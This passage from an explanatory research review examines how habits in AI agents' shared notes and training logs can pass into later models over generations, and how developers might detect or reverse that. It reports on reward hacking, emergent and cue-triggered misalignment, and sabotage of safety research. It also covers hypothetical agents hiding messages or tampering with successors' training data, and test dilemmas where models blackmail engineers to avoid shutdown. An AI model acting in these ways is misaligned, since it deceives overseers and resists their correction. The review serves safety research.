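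The effect was much smaller on TerminalBench, a set of realistic command-line tasks. The teacher's bad habit was to give every user full permission to read, change and run a file. The researchers replaced each such command in the logs with a more restrictive one. The student gave full permission in its first permission command on 2 of 26 tasks, and the untrained model never did. Dang and colleagues don't base their claim on this result, because two cases in a single run could be chance.

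The students also largely obeyed explicit prohibitions. When a task forbade deletion, nearly all groups broke the rule in 3 per cent of cases or fewer, although one did so in 14.1 per cent. The bias had changed how the students acted without instructions, which is also when a drifted habit would be hardest to notice.

### What the filter leaves behind

Dang and colleagues also had another model check the filtered plans for any hint of destruction. The model removed one of the 1,200 plans, and the students trained afterwards were no safer. They averaged 41.8 per cent, compared with 35.5 before, a difference well within the variation between runs.

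Checking plans one at a time may miss a pattern in the whole collection. The filter discarded between 39 and 84 per cent of the deleting teacher's plans, but almost none of the control teachers' plans. The deleting teacher's surviving plans covered only 22, 52 and 38 of the original 60 prompts in the three runs, whereas the controls' plans covered all 60. The teacher's bias therefore affected which tasks remained, even though no single plan revealed it, so the filter itself may have passed information about the bias to the student.

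The student with the fewest plans left after filtering (64) took destructive first actions most often, and the student with the most (245) took them least often. This fits the idea that heavy filtering explains the bias, but a stronger bias in the teacher could also explain it, because the filter would remove more of that teacher's plans and the teacher would have more bias to pass on. With the larger Qwen models, the filter kept most of the data and the bias still passed to the students, so heavy filtering can't be the whole explanation.

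Imitation of the visible actions doesn't explain the result either. The tools in the surviving plans were slightly less drastic than those in the format-matched control's plans, so copying them should have made the student more cautious. Dang and colleagues could not identify what carried the bias.

The bias may not have passed through subliminal learning, the effect that can pass a love of cats from one model to another through numbers. Nief and colleagues saw no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, the main model family in the agent experiment, and the agents' students trained on a few hundred plans at most. Some of the bias also seemed to pass from Llama to Qwen2.5-7B, although subliminal learning usually fails between unrelated models. Qwen chose a destructive action first in 25.5 per cent of tasks after training, up from 16.2 per cent before. But one of the three Qwen students did so less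 often than the untrained model, and the style of the plans could account for a rise of this size.

A pattern like this could arise in a company's logs. Suppose agents share a note about skipping slow tests, which leads them to skip the tests on small changes, and a developer removes every log in which an agent skips one. The filter removes far more logs of small changes than of large ones, so few of the remaining logs show an agent handling a small change carefully. Each remaining log looks fine on its own, but the next model has fewer examples to learn from on the tasks where the note did harm.

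### Honest answers to a dishonest prompt

In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, GPT-4o-mini cheated more after training on honest solutions. This experiment is closer to the case of agents' notes because the bias came from text in the teacher's context. With the prompt that encouraged cheating, the model cheated 28 per cent of the time. The researchers sampled ten answers per problem to find honest ones and removed any remaining hacks.

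They then trained one copy of the model on these answers with the prompt left in and another with the prompt removed. The copy trained with the prompt cheated less than before, and the one trained without it cheated more, even though removing the prompt might look like a sensible extra step in cleaning the data. The prompt explained the reasoning about tests in the honest answers, so without it the model learned to think this way by default.

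Subliminal learning can't account for the whole effect. The researchers trained several other OpenAI models on the same answers, and in every case removing the prompt led to more cheating than keeping it. A stricter filter might also have caught some of the reasoning about tests. But the finding complicates the results on skills, where removing the skill from the logs helped the model absorb it. Removing a drifted note before training may help the model absorb the note too.

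### When one bad habit leads to others

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can also produce quite different kinds. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect, called emergent misalignment, in 2025 when they fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice, although the training data contained only code.

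Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested whether taking shortcuts on tasks can have the same effect on agents. They gave Llama-3.3-70B 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so it could pass only by cheating, and hinted at ways to do so. After a short period of reinforcement learning, in the runs where the model had discovered cheating, it cheated almost every time. The researchers then tested for misconduct unrelated to code, with scenarios in which the model could use blackmail to stop a 
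system that would monitor it from being introduced, or frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. The models that had learned to cheat behaved worse across these tests, but those that never learned to cheat showed no such change.

Jose and Stastny also tried to prevent the spread by first training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful practice. The model then described reward hacking favorably, even when challenged. But after the same reinforcement learning, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on their combined measure of misalignment, while the models that had not been trained on the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. The model's stated views were therefore a poor guide to how later training would change it.

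Other experiments have had mixed results on how reliably reward hacking leads to other kinds of misalignment. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also sabotaged safety research. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3-mini became misaligned when reinforcement learning rewarded it for incorrect answers. By contrast, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models that learned to cheat without becoming seriously misaligned in other ways.

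Mixing bad examples with plenty of good ones may hide the problem instead of removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a user bored on a road trip.

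They found the same pattern with a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When a fifth of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 22.3 per cent when it was instructed to format its answers as Python code. Similar cues could also trigger misalignment after training on the insecure code first and then on up to 10,000 good conversations. A few bad logs that a filter misses could therefore leave a problem that appears only when a task resembles them, and a developer's standard safety tests might never include such a task.

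It is harder to say whether skipping tests would spread in this way. Spread seems to depend partly on what the behaviour means in context. In the original work on insecure code, Betley and colleagues saw no spread when the user had asked for the code for teaching purposes, although Dubiński and colleagues later found some when prompts resembled the training data. Jose and Stastny likewise prevented most of the spread with a training prompt that described cheating as acceptable.

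An agent that skips tests because a note allows it is following instructions, so training on its logs may do little harm beyond teaching the habit. But once a developer removes the note, the same logs show an agent skipping tests without permission. A model trained on them might learn something worse about what kind of agent it is, though no experiment has compared the two versions.

### Biases that researchers chose

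The experiments on subliminal learning and on deletion all used teachers with a bias that researchers had deliberately installed, rather than one that arose gradually in notes that agents wrote and shared. Researchers trained the deletion teacher on examples until it chose deletion in more than 80 per cent of relevant tasks. They gave the chess teacher a steering vector designed to make it cheat, and they explicitly told the cat-loving teachers to love cats.

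A drifted note would probably give agents a weaker and less uniform bias, which might be harder to pass on. But a company's agents could produce far more than 400 trajectories in a month, and many would involve the habit itself. The existing experiments don't show which difference would matter more.

In two of the experiments, the bad behaviour arose by itself. o4-mini cheated on the number puzzles without encouragement, and the models that Shao and colleagues trained on their own coding problems became less cautious even though the problems were harmless. But other models learned o4-mini's cheating from trajectories that openly showed it, and neither experiment involved notes. Researchers have not yet tested what a model learns from the cleaned logs of agents that followed a naturally drifted note.

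## Would a shift in the notes grow or fade over model generations?

Once a bad habit has passed from notes into one model's weights, later rounds of training may weaken or strengthen it. The result depends largely on whether the developer starts each round from the previous model's weights or from a clean base model, and on whether training only copies the habit or also rewards it. In experiments that followed a trait through several generations, it mostly held steady or faded. It grew reliably only when each model inherited its predecessor's weights and training kept favouring the trait. None of these experiments involved notes, so the case for growth through notes is still theoretical.

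### Values that give an agent a reason to spread them

Alex Mallen's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (Redwood Research, 2025) gives the main argument that a shift would grow. An agent with values about the long run can serve them by getting later copies to share them, so it is more likely to write notes that pass them on. A value that few copies held at first could then become common, a process Mallen calls memetic spread. Most habits give an agent no such reason to promote them. An agent that skips slow tests may mention this in a note, but it gains nothing if later copies skip them too. Mallen thinks that many of the values that would spread memetically are dangerous.

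Mallen's example is a model that sometimes dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. It usually responds in small ways, such as swapping filler tokens for more pleasant ones. Occasionally it writes a striking note about the treatment in a memory that people can't read, to make later copies more inclined to help. Over time this could grow into a lasting goal, strong enough for the model to secretly tamper with the training data of future models.

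Stored text can also change what an agent does with the values it already has. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (Herd, 2025) makes this argument with the example of an agent that concludes that some animals or AI systems count as people and saves the conclusion. The agent still aims to be helpful and harmless to people, but it now applies that aim quite differently. Herd expects that an agent that keeps reflecting might settle on more coherent values, and says this could be good or bad.

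*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a 2026 series on the forum LessWrong, adds that reflection matters more once agents can keep its results. One copy's conclusions can then spread to all the others through shared memory. Shared weight updates could also spread them, without leaving a note anyone could read. These mechanisms could build on each other. For example, an agent might pick up a bad goal that appears only in certain situations, broaden it through reflection, and then pass it on.

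### What stands in the way

Mallen calls the risk "currently speculative". There was no clear case of it at the time, and it was unclear whether such values would spread through stored text, shared workspaces or updated weights. The example also assumes a memory that people can't read, but Claude Code's notes and most skill libraries are plain text.

Space in the context is also limited, so only some notes are kept. A tip that speeds up today's task proves useful within hours, but a note that serves a distant goal has to be kept through many rounds of sorting before it becomes useful. Shortcuts such as skipping tests therefore seem more likely to spread in the near future than plans to gain influence.

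Another obstacle arises when a developer trains a model on people's ratings of its work. People then decide how strongly to reinforce each action, so, as Mallen points out, an agent has no intended way to pass a message to its successors. To send one anyway, it would have to behave in ways designed to steer its own training, perhaps in coordination with other copies. But a developer who fine-tunes a model on agents' own text gives those agents a direct way to pass messages on.

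Habits don't need such a channel if the people who choose the training data like the results. Falahati, Amiri and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Game*, analysed a loop in which a developer selects some of a model's outputs, trains the next model on them, and then lets the public choose which of the new outputs survive. Both choose by comparing outputs in groups of $K$. One round of choosing multiplies the share of an output $x$ by

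$$H(x) = K\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\exp r(x)}{\exp r(x) + \exp r(Y_1) + \cdots + \exp r(Y_{K-1})}\right]$$

where $r$ is the reward that the chooser gives an output, and $Y_1$ to $Y_{K-1}$ are the other outputs in the group. Suppose that 10 per cent of runs skip the slow tests, that the chooser compares runs in pairs, and that skipping raises the reward by 0.5 because the work arrives sooner. With these invented numbers, $H$ is about 1.22 for the runs that skip, so their share rises to 12.2 per cent after one round and to over half after ten.

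Falahati and colleagues prove that if the developer and the public like entirely different outputs, the developer decides what survives, and the public can only choose among the outputs the developer likes best. This supports the reply that developers are in control, but only over behaviour that affects the developer's reward. If careful and careless work earn the same reward, and users prefer the careless work because it is faster, it displaces the careful work. If users are indifferent too, the two kinds of work keep their original proportions. The proofs assume that each model perfectly reproduces the selected data and that preferences never change.

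An imperfect safety test creates a similar gap. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated populations of models, each represented by a set of beliefs, without using language models. Every belief had a test score and a true value, and models with better scores left more copies. Eicher counted a belief as deceptive if it scored well but did harm. When scores had no relation to true value, about a quarter of beliefs were deceptive at the start and 34.7 per cent at the end. When the two matched perfectly, no deceptive beliefs remained. Stricter selection made the population settle faster but hardly changed the end state.

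In another version of the simulation, a tenth of the beliefs came from a group designed to be deceptive, and the final share of deceptive beliefs was 31.8 per cent. The real increase was probably smaller than these figures suggest, because some beliefs from the other groups could also meet the definition of deceptive. The simulation shows how selection can favour harmful beliefs, but not how fast this would happen in a language model.

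### A small model of the loop

A pair of equations can show how these forces might combine. They are only an illustration, and nobody has measured the numbers. Let $w$ be the strength of a bad tendency in a model working without notes, and $m$ its strength in the shared notes. One generation later, the values are

$$w' = (1-a)(w + ckm)$$

$$m' = sm + uw'$$

The notes affect the agents' behaviour with strength $k$, and training copies a share $c$ of that effect into the weights. Alignment training, meaning whatever the developer does to make the model behave well, then removes a share $a$ of the tendency. A share $s$ of the old notes survives, and the new model writes its own tendency into the notes with strength $u$.

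To find the border between growth and decline, suppose that neither quantity changes from one generation to the next. The first equation then becomes $aw = (1-a)ckm$ and the second becomes $(1-s)m = uw$. Multiplying them together and cancelling $wm$ gives the border, and the shift fades if

$$a(1-s) > u(1-a)ck$$

The left side combines the losses from alignment training and from deleting notes. The right side is the strength of the round trip from notes to weights and back. Once the early ups and downs are over, both quantities change by the same factor in every generation, which is the larger solution $\lambda$ of

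$$\lambda^2 - \big[(1-a) + s + u(1-a)ck\big]\lambda + (1-a)s = 0$$

Below are the factors for four cases, all with $u = 0.4$, $c = 0.6$ and $k = 0.5$.

| Removed by alignment training ($a$) | Notes kept ($s$) | Training starts from | Factor per generation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | Previous model | 0.89 | Fades |
| 10% | 50% | Previous model | 1.10 | Grows |
| 10% | None | Previous model | 1.008 | Grows slightly |
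| 10% | 50% | Clean base model | 0.61 | Fades |

If each generation multiplies the shift by 0.89, it halves about every six generations, and at 1.10 it doubles in a little over seven. Depending on the developer, a generation can last five hours, as with Cursor's live training, or many months. A five-hour update would presumably copy much less each time, though.

When the factor is 1.10, the tendency weakens in the notes before it strengthens again. If it starts only in the notes, with $m = 1$ and $w = 0$, its strength there over the next five generations is 0.61, 0.47, 0.43, 0.44 and 0.47. Its strength in the weights rises steadily over the same generations, from 0.27 to 0.62. A developer who checked only the notes would see three generations of improvement while the model got worse.

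If alignment training removes only 10 per cent of the tendency, deleting all the notes after every generation doesn't quite make the shift fade, because the new model writes the tendency back into the empty notes. The growth factor per generation is $(1-a)(1+uck) = 0.9 \times 1.12 = 1.008$. Removing 11 per cent would make the shift fade. Even at 10 per cent, deleting the notes initially cuts the tendency to about a quarter of its original strength, and at 0.8 per cent growth per generation it would take 87 generations to double.

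Starting from a clean base model removes the inherited $w$ from the first equation, which is why the factor drops to 0.61. But this is too optimistic if the developer trains the clean model on the previous model's logs, because those logs also show the previous model's own tendency. If training copies the same share of that tendency, the first equation becomes

$$w' = (1-a)c(w + km)$$

and the factor rises to 0.82. The shift still fades, but only because the copying is incomplete. If training copied more than about 79 per cent of the behaviour in the logs, the shift would grow despite the clean start.

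Mallen's argument concerns $u$, which will be higher for a value that leads agents to write it into the notes on purpose than for an ordinary habit. If alignment training removes 30 per cent of the shift and half the notes are kept, an ordinary habit fades, but a value with $u$ above about 0.71 would grow. If every note is kept, as in MetaClaw's skill library, then $s = 1$ and the left side of the condition is zero, so the shift grows unless alignment training removes it completely.

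These equations leave out a lot. They put no upper limit on skipped tests, although an agent can't skip more tests than it has, and they keep every share constant. Zhao and colleagues found that agents became less safe from notes alone, so $k$ can be above zero. The chosen $c$ is close to the 64.8 per cent that Gou and colleagues measured for useful experience on familiar tasks, but nobody has measured $c$ for a drifted value, and $a$ and $u$ are guesses.

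### Traits followed through several generations

Experiments on single traits test part of this picture. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, including misalignment, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), superstitious optimism about luck, and a mystical tone they called bliss. In each cycle, the current model answered everyday questions about work, health and other personal decisions, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the answers. GPT-4o-mini rated the strength of the trait out of 100. The researchers counted a run as growth if, in any cycle from the fourth onwards, the score was at least 15 points higher than the first trained model's.

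Most traits held steady or faded. With enough training examples, bliss stayed at about the same level for 20 cycles. Growth was rare and depended on small details. In one set-up, the luck trait grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples of it, but with 26 it faded almost to nothing by the sixth cycle. When the researchers repeated the 24-example run ten times from the same first model, with different random choices, the trait never grew. Sycophancy grew in five of ten such repeats, but not when they retrained the first model too. In a version where models wrote documents instead of answering questions, traits grew in only 12 of 270 trials.

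In these fine-tuning experiments, growth also tended to ruin the model's writing. By the end of one run, the model scored close to the maximum for belief in luck, but its answers were mostly repeated emojis, which a developer would notice at once.

The results were different with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. Its loss for a chosen answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$ to the same question $x$ is

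$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model. The setting $\beta$ controls how strongly training holds the new model close to the reference. Roe and colleagues took the chosen answers from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original, to imitate users who consistently prefer newer outputs. Each cycle started from the latest weights and also used that latest model as the reference. The method therefore limited how far the model moved in one cycle, but not how far it could move over many.

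Under these conditions, traits grew reliably across a wide range of settings, and in some runs they reached an extreme. The answers usually stayed coherent, although sentences became much shorter. When every cycle instead started from the original model, traits grew in only one configuration, which used a constant learning rate and a lot of data per cycle, and the growth stopped after the second cycle.

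This matches the small model's prediction that a clean start helps, but the cause of the growth is different. The equations assume that training after each round weakens the tendency, whereas this DPO set-up rewarded it, so $a$ is effectively negative. Cursor's live training is the closest commercial example because it repeatedly updates a model from user feedback. But it has no built-in preference for the latest model's answers, and Cursor can change the reward when it notices a problem.

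Roe and colleagues used small datasets, single questions and only 12 test questions per trait. They also planted the traits themselves. Their results are good evidence that repeated copying doesn't automatically make a trait keep growing, but they don't cover agents that carry notes from one generation to the next.

### Slow fading that a test can miss

A trait that fades can still last a long time, even when the training data never mention it. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) extended the experiments on subliminal learning from one generation to ten in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls, then trained a fresh copy of the base model on filtered lists of numbers that the fine-tuned model had written. This copy wrote the lists for the next copy, and so on.

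The first model mentioned owls in all its answers to questions about choosing an animal. The rate fell to 55.6 per cent in the next generation, averaged over three chains of models, and to 21.1 per cent in the tenth. The untrained model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

The decline slowed. On average, each generation kept 86 per cent of the previous one's rate between the first and fifth generations, and 93 per cent between the fifth and tenth. In the small model, a fading shift eventually shrinks by the same factor each generation, so the model may underestimate how long a weak tendency can persist. Ten generations were too few for Vo and colleagues to tell whether the preference would disappear or settle at a low level.

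They also measured how far each model's activations had moved in the direction associated with the owl preference. In the tenth generation, this shift was still about 57 per cent as large as in the first model. It closely followed a power law,

$$\pi_k \propto k^{-0.11}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the size of the shift in generation $k$. Each doubling in the number of generations would then cost only about 7 per cent of it. If the pattern continued, which nobody has tested, 45 per cent would remain after 100 generations.

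The owl preference could also be present without showing in behaviour. Without Qwen's standard opening instruction, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls in 180 answers, but the shift in their activations remained. Adding a shift taken from one of these models made the untrained model mention owls, even without the instruction. A safety test run under slightly different instructions could miss a habit in the same way.

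The three chains probably show more persistence than a typical chain would. Vo and colleagues chose two of the starting models because the filter kept many of their answers, and in another chain the first model produced so few usable number lists that the preference died out. They also used a harmless trait and a low-rank adapter, the kind of training where subliminal learning works best. But they never asked a model to pass the preference on, and none of the training rewarded it.

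They suggest rerunning the experiment without the fresh start to see whether the trait would then grow. Other work on continued training gives some reason for concern. In the models that Shao and colleagues trained on their own coding problems, safety kept declining as training went on. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports that initially aligned agents moved towards unaligned behaviour as they kept adapting to experience, and that bad strategies spread between agents. These experiments measure change within one continuing system, so they don't test whether a habit survives a change of model.

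### What research on model collapse adds

Researchers have studied repeated training on model output for longer in the context of model collapse, the loss of quality or variety when generative models train on output from earlier ones. In a much-cited 2024 *Nature* paper, Shumailov and colleagues reported that language models retrained on their own text produced repeated phrases within ten generations.

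*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) made this look less certain. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues trained small language models on a collection of simple children's stories, then trained new models on stories that the previous ones had written. The models got worse with each generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed as good or improved when the new stories were added to the originals. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so keeping a fixed starting collection seems to have helped even though people hadn't written it.

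The researchers explain the difference with a series of simple linear models, each fitted to data from the one before. If $E_n$ is the error in generation $n$ and the input variables are independent and equally scaled, then

$$\frac{E_n}{E_1} = n \ \text{ when data are replaced}, \qquad \frac{E_n}{E_1} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{6} \ \text{ when data accumulate}$$

After 100 generations, the error is 100 times its original size if each generation's data replaces the last, but only about 1.6 times if the data accumulates. The amount of data doesn't fully explain this difference. If each generation trains on a larger dataset made entirely by the previous model, the error still grows without limit, though slowly, and is about five times its original size after 100 generations.

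Later papers disagree about how far this protection goes, partly because they define collapse differently. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that mixed data generally does worse than the same amount of real data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. *Model non-collapse* (2025) proves that a constant share of real samples prevents collapse in the simple problem of estimating how often each of several outcomes occurs. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) shows that accumulating data prevents collapse under standard mathematical assumptions, even as the real share approaches zero, but that collapse can be arbitrarily fast when these assumptions fail. According to the summary of the field in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), stability depends on the quality of the first model, the share of real data retained and how the sample size changes.

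For agents, the closest equivalent of real data would be human work or logs from before the notes drifted. Keeping these in the training set should pull each new model back towards the original behaviour. It may not remove a particular habit, because a low average error can hide a rare problem. In the experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, training data with 1.2 per cent cheating examples was enough to make later reinforcement learning go wrong.

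Collapse also tends to remove rare behaviours, whether they are good or bad. If a behaviour appears in one run in 1,000, there is a 37 per cent chance that a random sample of 1,000 runs won't contain it. A new habit caused by drift could disappear this way before it spread, but so could a useful precaution, such as running a special test before an unusual kind of change.

### When the same push returns every generation

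Some of the fastest collapses may have had a technical cause. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) retrained eight small language models on their own text. Models choose each token partly at random, and software generates the randomness from a number called a seed. When the researchers used one seed for every request in every generation, the share of unique four-word sequences in StableLM-2-1.6B's text fell from 98 to 15 per cent within three generations. When they changed the shared seed each generation, the share was still about 95 per cent.

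With a shared seed, the same tokens get lucky at the same point in every text. Training makes those tokens more probable, and if the same seed returns, they are lucky again. Liu and Han describe this with an approximate formula, given here in slightly different notation:

$$p_{g+1} \approx p_g + \eta\,[q_x(p_g) - p_g], \qquad q_x(p) = e^{-x(1-p)/p}$$

Here $p_g$ is a token's probability in generation $g$, and $x$ is its random draw, which averages 1, with smaller values favouring the token. The token appears at that point in a share $q_x(p_g)$ of texts, and training moves its probability a fraction $\eta$ of the way from $p_g$ to that share. Suppose a token has a probability of 5 per cent and a favourable draw of 0.1, and $\eta = 0.5$. If the token gets the same draw in every generation, its probability rises from 5 to 10, 25 and then 50 per cent over three generations. If the draw changes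 each generation, favourable and unfavourable draws cancel out on average.

Removing the cause only partly undid the damage. After three generations, Liu and Han gave every request its own seed, but the phrase that had filled all the texts still opened 46 per cent of them because it was by then in the model's weights.

Separate seeds from the beginning prevented the rapid loss of variety, but five of the eight models still drifted slowly and three became incoherent. Liu and Han tested starting from a clean base model with only one model, and it made no difference to the slow drift. In Roe and colleagues' DPO experiments, by contrast, a clean start stopped the growth. A likely reason is that Liu and Han's training didn't reward a particular direction, so there was no consistent change for inherited weights to accumulate. *SIGMA* (2026) treats inheriting both data and weights as the case closest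 to real practice, so developers can't assume that results from clean-start experiments apply to them.

Shared notes could provide a steady push of this kind. All copies of an agent read the same line, and if the line survives consolidation, the next generation reads it too. In Liu and Han's experiments, a phrase took over within three generations only when all requests shared the same draws and those draws were repeated each generation. If notes work similarly, the riskiest line would be one that many agents read and that stays in the notes through several rounds of training. Mistakes that differ between agents, or that disappear from the notes between rounds, would be more likely to cancel out.

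## How could developers catch, limit or undo an entrenched shift?

If the riskiest notes are those that many agents read through several rounds of training, developers can deal with them most easily before the first round. After that, they have to change the training run or repair the finished model. No known study has tried any of these measures on drift that began in shared notes and passed through several generations of weights. Researchers have tested clean restarts, mixed data and discarding notes on parts of the loop, and have tested alignment training outside it. Detailed records of which notes shaped which logs, tests with several sets of notes, and forecasts of how an agent will develop are still mostly proposals.

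### Notes that people can read

Developers can correct a bad entry in a model's memory only if they can read it. Mallen, in the essay for Redwood Research, recommends keeping long-term memory in text, because the alternative is a store of numbers that only the model can use. Because its model's notes were readable, Procedural Memory Distillation found the test-taking shortcuts in them and removed most of those shortcuts.

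A denser format may replace text if it makes agents more capable, and Mallen thinks a model could easily hide a message in harmless-looking text. A more ordinary problem is that notes can do damage even when nothing in them is wrong. The notes that led an agent to pour water on an alarm clock, for example, gave sensible advice about finding objects.

Reading notes line by line won't catch this, so Mallen also suggests tracking how often agents refer to each note and which notes change their behaviour. A developer could ask the agent whether its memory shows signs of a spreading value, but a copy of the model from before the change would be a better choice, because the agent might not report a value it has come to share.

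### Which notes shaped which log?

MetaClaw's version stamps record which skill library an agent had, but not which skills in it mattered. A fuller provenance record would list every note in the agent's context, the version of each note, and the model that wrote it. A developer who discovers in June that a note from March was wrong could then use the record to find the logs to check. The list would take up little space compared with the agent's log. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes a similar record for weights, which would log in detail what a model learned from use so that investigators could later work out how its behaviour changed.

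The list shows only what the agent had in its context. A note that every agent loads will appear in every record, whether or not it changed anything. A developer could estimate its influence by having the model score each logged action twice, with the note and without it:

$$I_t(n) = \log p_\theta(a_t \mid h_t, M) - \log p_\theta(a_t \mid h_t, M \setminus n)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $h_t$ is the history up to that point, $M$ is the set of notes in context, and $M \setminus n$ is the same set without note $n$. If the probability that the model skips the slow tests is 60 per cent with the note and 5 per cent without it, the score is $\log 12$, or about 2.5. A score of zero means the note made no difference at that step. Computing the score requires the model to process the log again, but not to rerun the task.

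No known study has used this score to trace drift, and it can miss a note's influence when the agent writes out its reasoning before acting. For example, an agent might write that the tests can wait and then skip them. Removing the note leaves that sentence in the history, so the skip still looks likely and its score falls towards zero. The developer would have to score the agent's reasoning as well as its actions.

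Searching the reasoning for mentions of the note would be simpler, but newer models may write out less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

Notes also build on other notes, so a useful record would include the older notes an agent could see when it wrote a new one. But if all agents read the whole shared store, almost every note will soon build on almost every earlier one, directly or indirectly, and the record will no longer narrow the search.

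### Raw logs and separate stores

A developer who has the original logs can restore conditions that a note has lost. If consolidation dropped the words "for small changes", the first logs should show which changes the agent was working on. By default, Claude Code deletes old transcripts and keeps the notes, which makes this recovery harder. Keeping transcripts takes storage, and privacy rules may forbid it. Logs written after the drift also show agents following the bad note, so the developer needs logs from before the drift as well.

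Separate stores limit how many tasks a bad note can affect. Inhar (2026), in *Agentic Memory Should Localize Compression*, measures the side effects of a memory update by how far it changes the agent's behaviour on tasks it could already handle. If an update doesn't alter which part of the memory the agent consults for a task, it can change behaviour only on tasks that use the updated part. A simple form of the argument is

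$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[D(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid x),\, \pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid x))\big] \le \Pr(\text{updated part is retrieved}) \times D_{\max}$$

where $x$ is a task, $D$ measures the difference between the agent's behaviour before and after the update, and $D_{\max}$ is the largest difference possible. With ten stores that each serve a tenth of the tasks, a bad edit to one store can affect at most a tenth of them. The developer can also compare groups. If only the agents using one store skip tests, the cause is probably in that store or in the kind of work they do.

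This protection ends when the developer pools the logs for training, because the new model serves all ten groups. Separate stores also stop agents from learning useful things from one another.

Mallen also suggests deleting long-term memory from time to time. In Procedural Memory Distillation, discarding the notes after every training step lowered scores by only a few points. The drop would probably be larger for an office assistant, which has to remember people and deadlines, because the questions in that study were self-contained. Deleting the memory also won't remove a habit that is already in the weights, because the model can write it into the empty store.

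### Starting again from a clean model

A developer can train each generation from the same early base model instead of the latest one, which discards whatever the previous model's weights had absorbed. This is one of the few measures that researchers have tested over several generations, though never with notes. Restarting from the base model stopped nearly all the growth in the preference-training experiments by Roe and colleagues. In the experiments by Vo and colleagues, it weakened the models' preference for owls, but the preference persisted because each model still trained on data from the one before.

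A clean start from the base model takes more computation as records build up. If a developer trains once a month on that month's records, a year of updates covers 12 months of data. If every update instead starts from the base model and uses all the records so far, the total is $1 + 2 + \cdots + 12 = 78$ months of data. A company that releases a new version every five hours could hardly start clean each time, but it could do so every few months.

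A base model's earlier training can also affect what it learns later. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before fine-tuning them on examples of good behaviour. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on the documents. In one case, described in The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better*, both models learned the same preferences about cheese. One had been trained on documents that explained these preferences by pro-American values, and it later took pro-American positions on policy. The other's documents explained them by affordability, and it came to prefer accessible products in art and fashion.

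The documents in this study were written as explanations, so the result may not extend to logs. If it does, the same alignment training could have a different effect on a model trained on months of drifted logs than on one that wasn't.

### Mixing in independent data

Independent data means work that the drifted notes did not influence, such as human work or logs from before the drift. Work on model collapse suggests that keeping such data stabilises repeated training, and a small calculation shows how much it might help with a habit. Suppose a share $\rho$ of the training data is independent, the notes add $\delta$ percentage points of test-skipping to the agents' logs in every generation, and each new model copies the average of its data. If the current model skips tests $x$ points more often than it should, the next one's excess is

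$$x' = (1-\rho)(x + \delta)$$

which settles at

$$x^* = \frac{(1-\rho)\,\delta}{\rho}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bad note pushes a habit up by 5 points in each generation. With 30 per cent independent data, the excess settles at about 12 points. With 10 per cent, it settles at 45. Once someone deletes the note, the excess halves in about two generations in the first case and in between six and seven in the second. Mixing in independent data works best alongside cleaning the notes, because it limits the habit but doesn't remove it while the bad note remains.

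Human work is expensive, and old logs go out of date as tools and projects change. Training on logs from another company's model carries less risk of subliminal learning but passes on that model's habits. Adding good data can hide a problem without removing it, as happened when Dubiński, Betley and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary conversations.

### Repeating alignment training

The measures described so far work best when the developer knows what has drifted. Alignment training could help even with a habit nobody has noticed, if the effects of that training carry over to situations unlike the training examples.

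Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tested agents on fictional dilemmas in which an agent could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over three kinds of dilemma.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
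| The same, with reasoning about values | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples with such reasoning | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

To get the reasoning about values, the researchers put an instruction about careful ethical thinking in the model's context, collected its answers, and removed the instruction before training on them. This process, called context distillation, could also carry a bad note into the weights.

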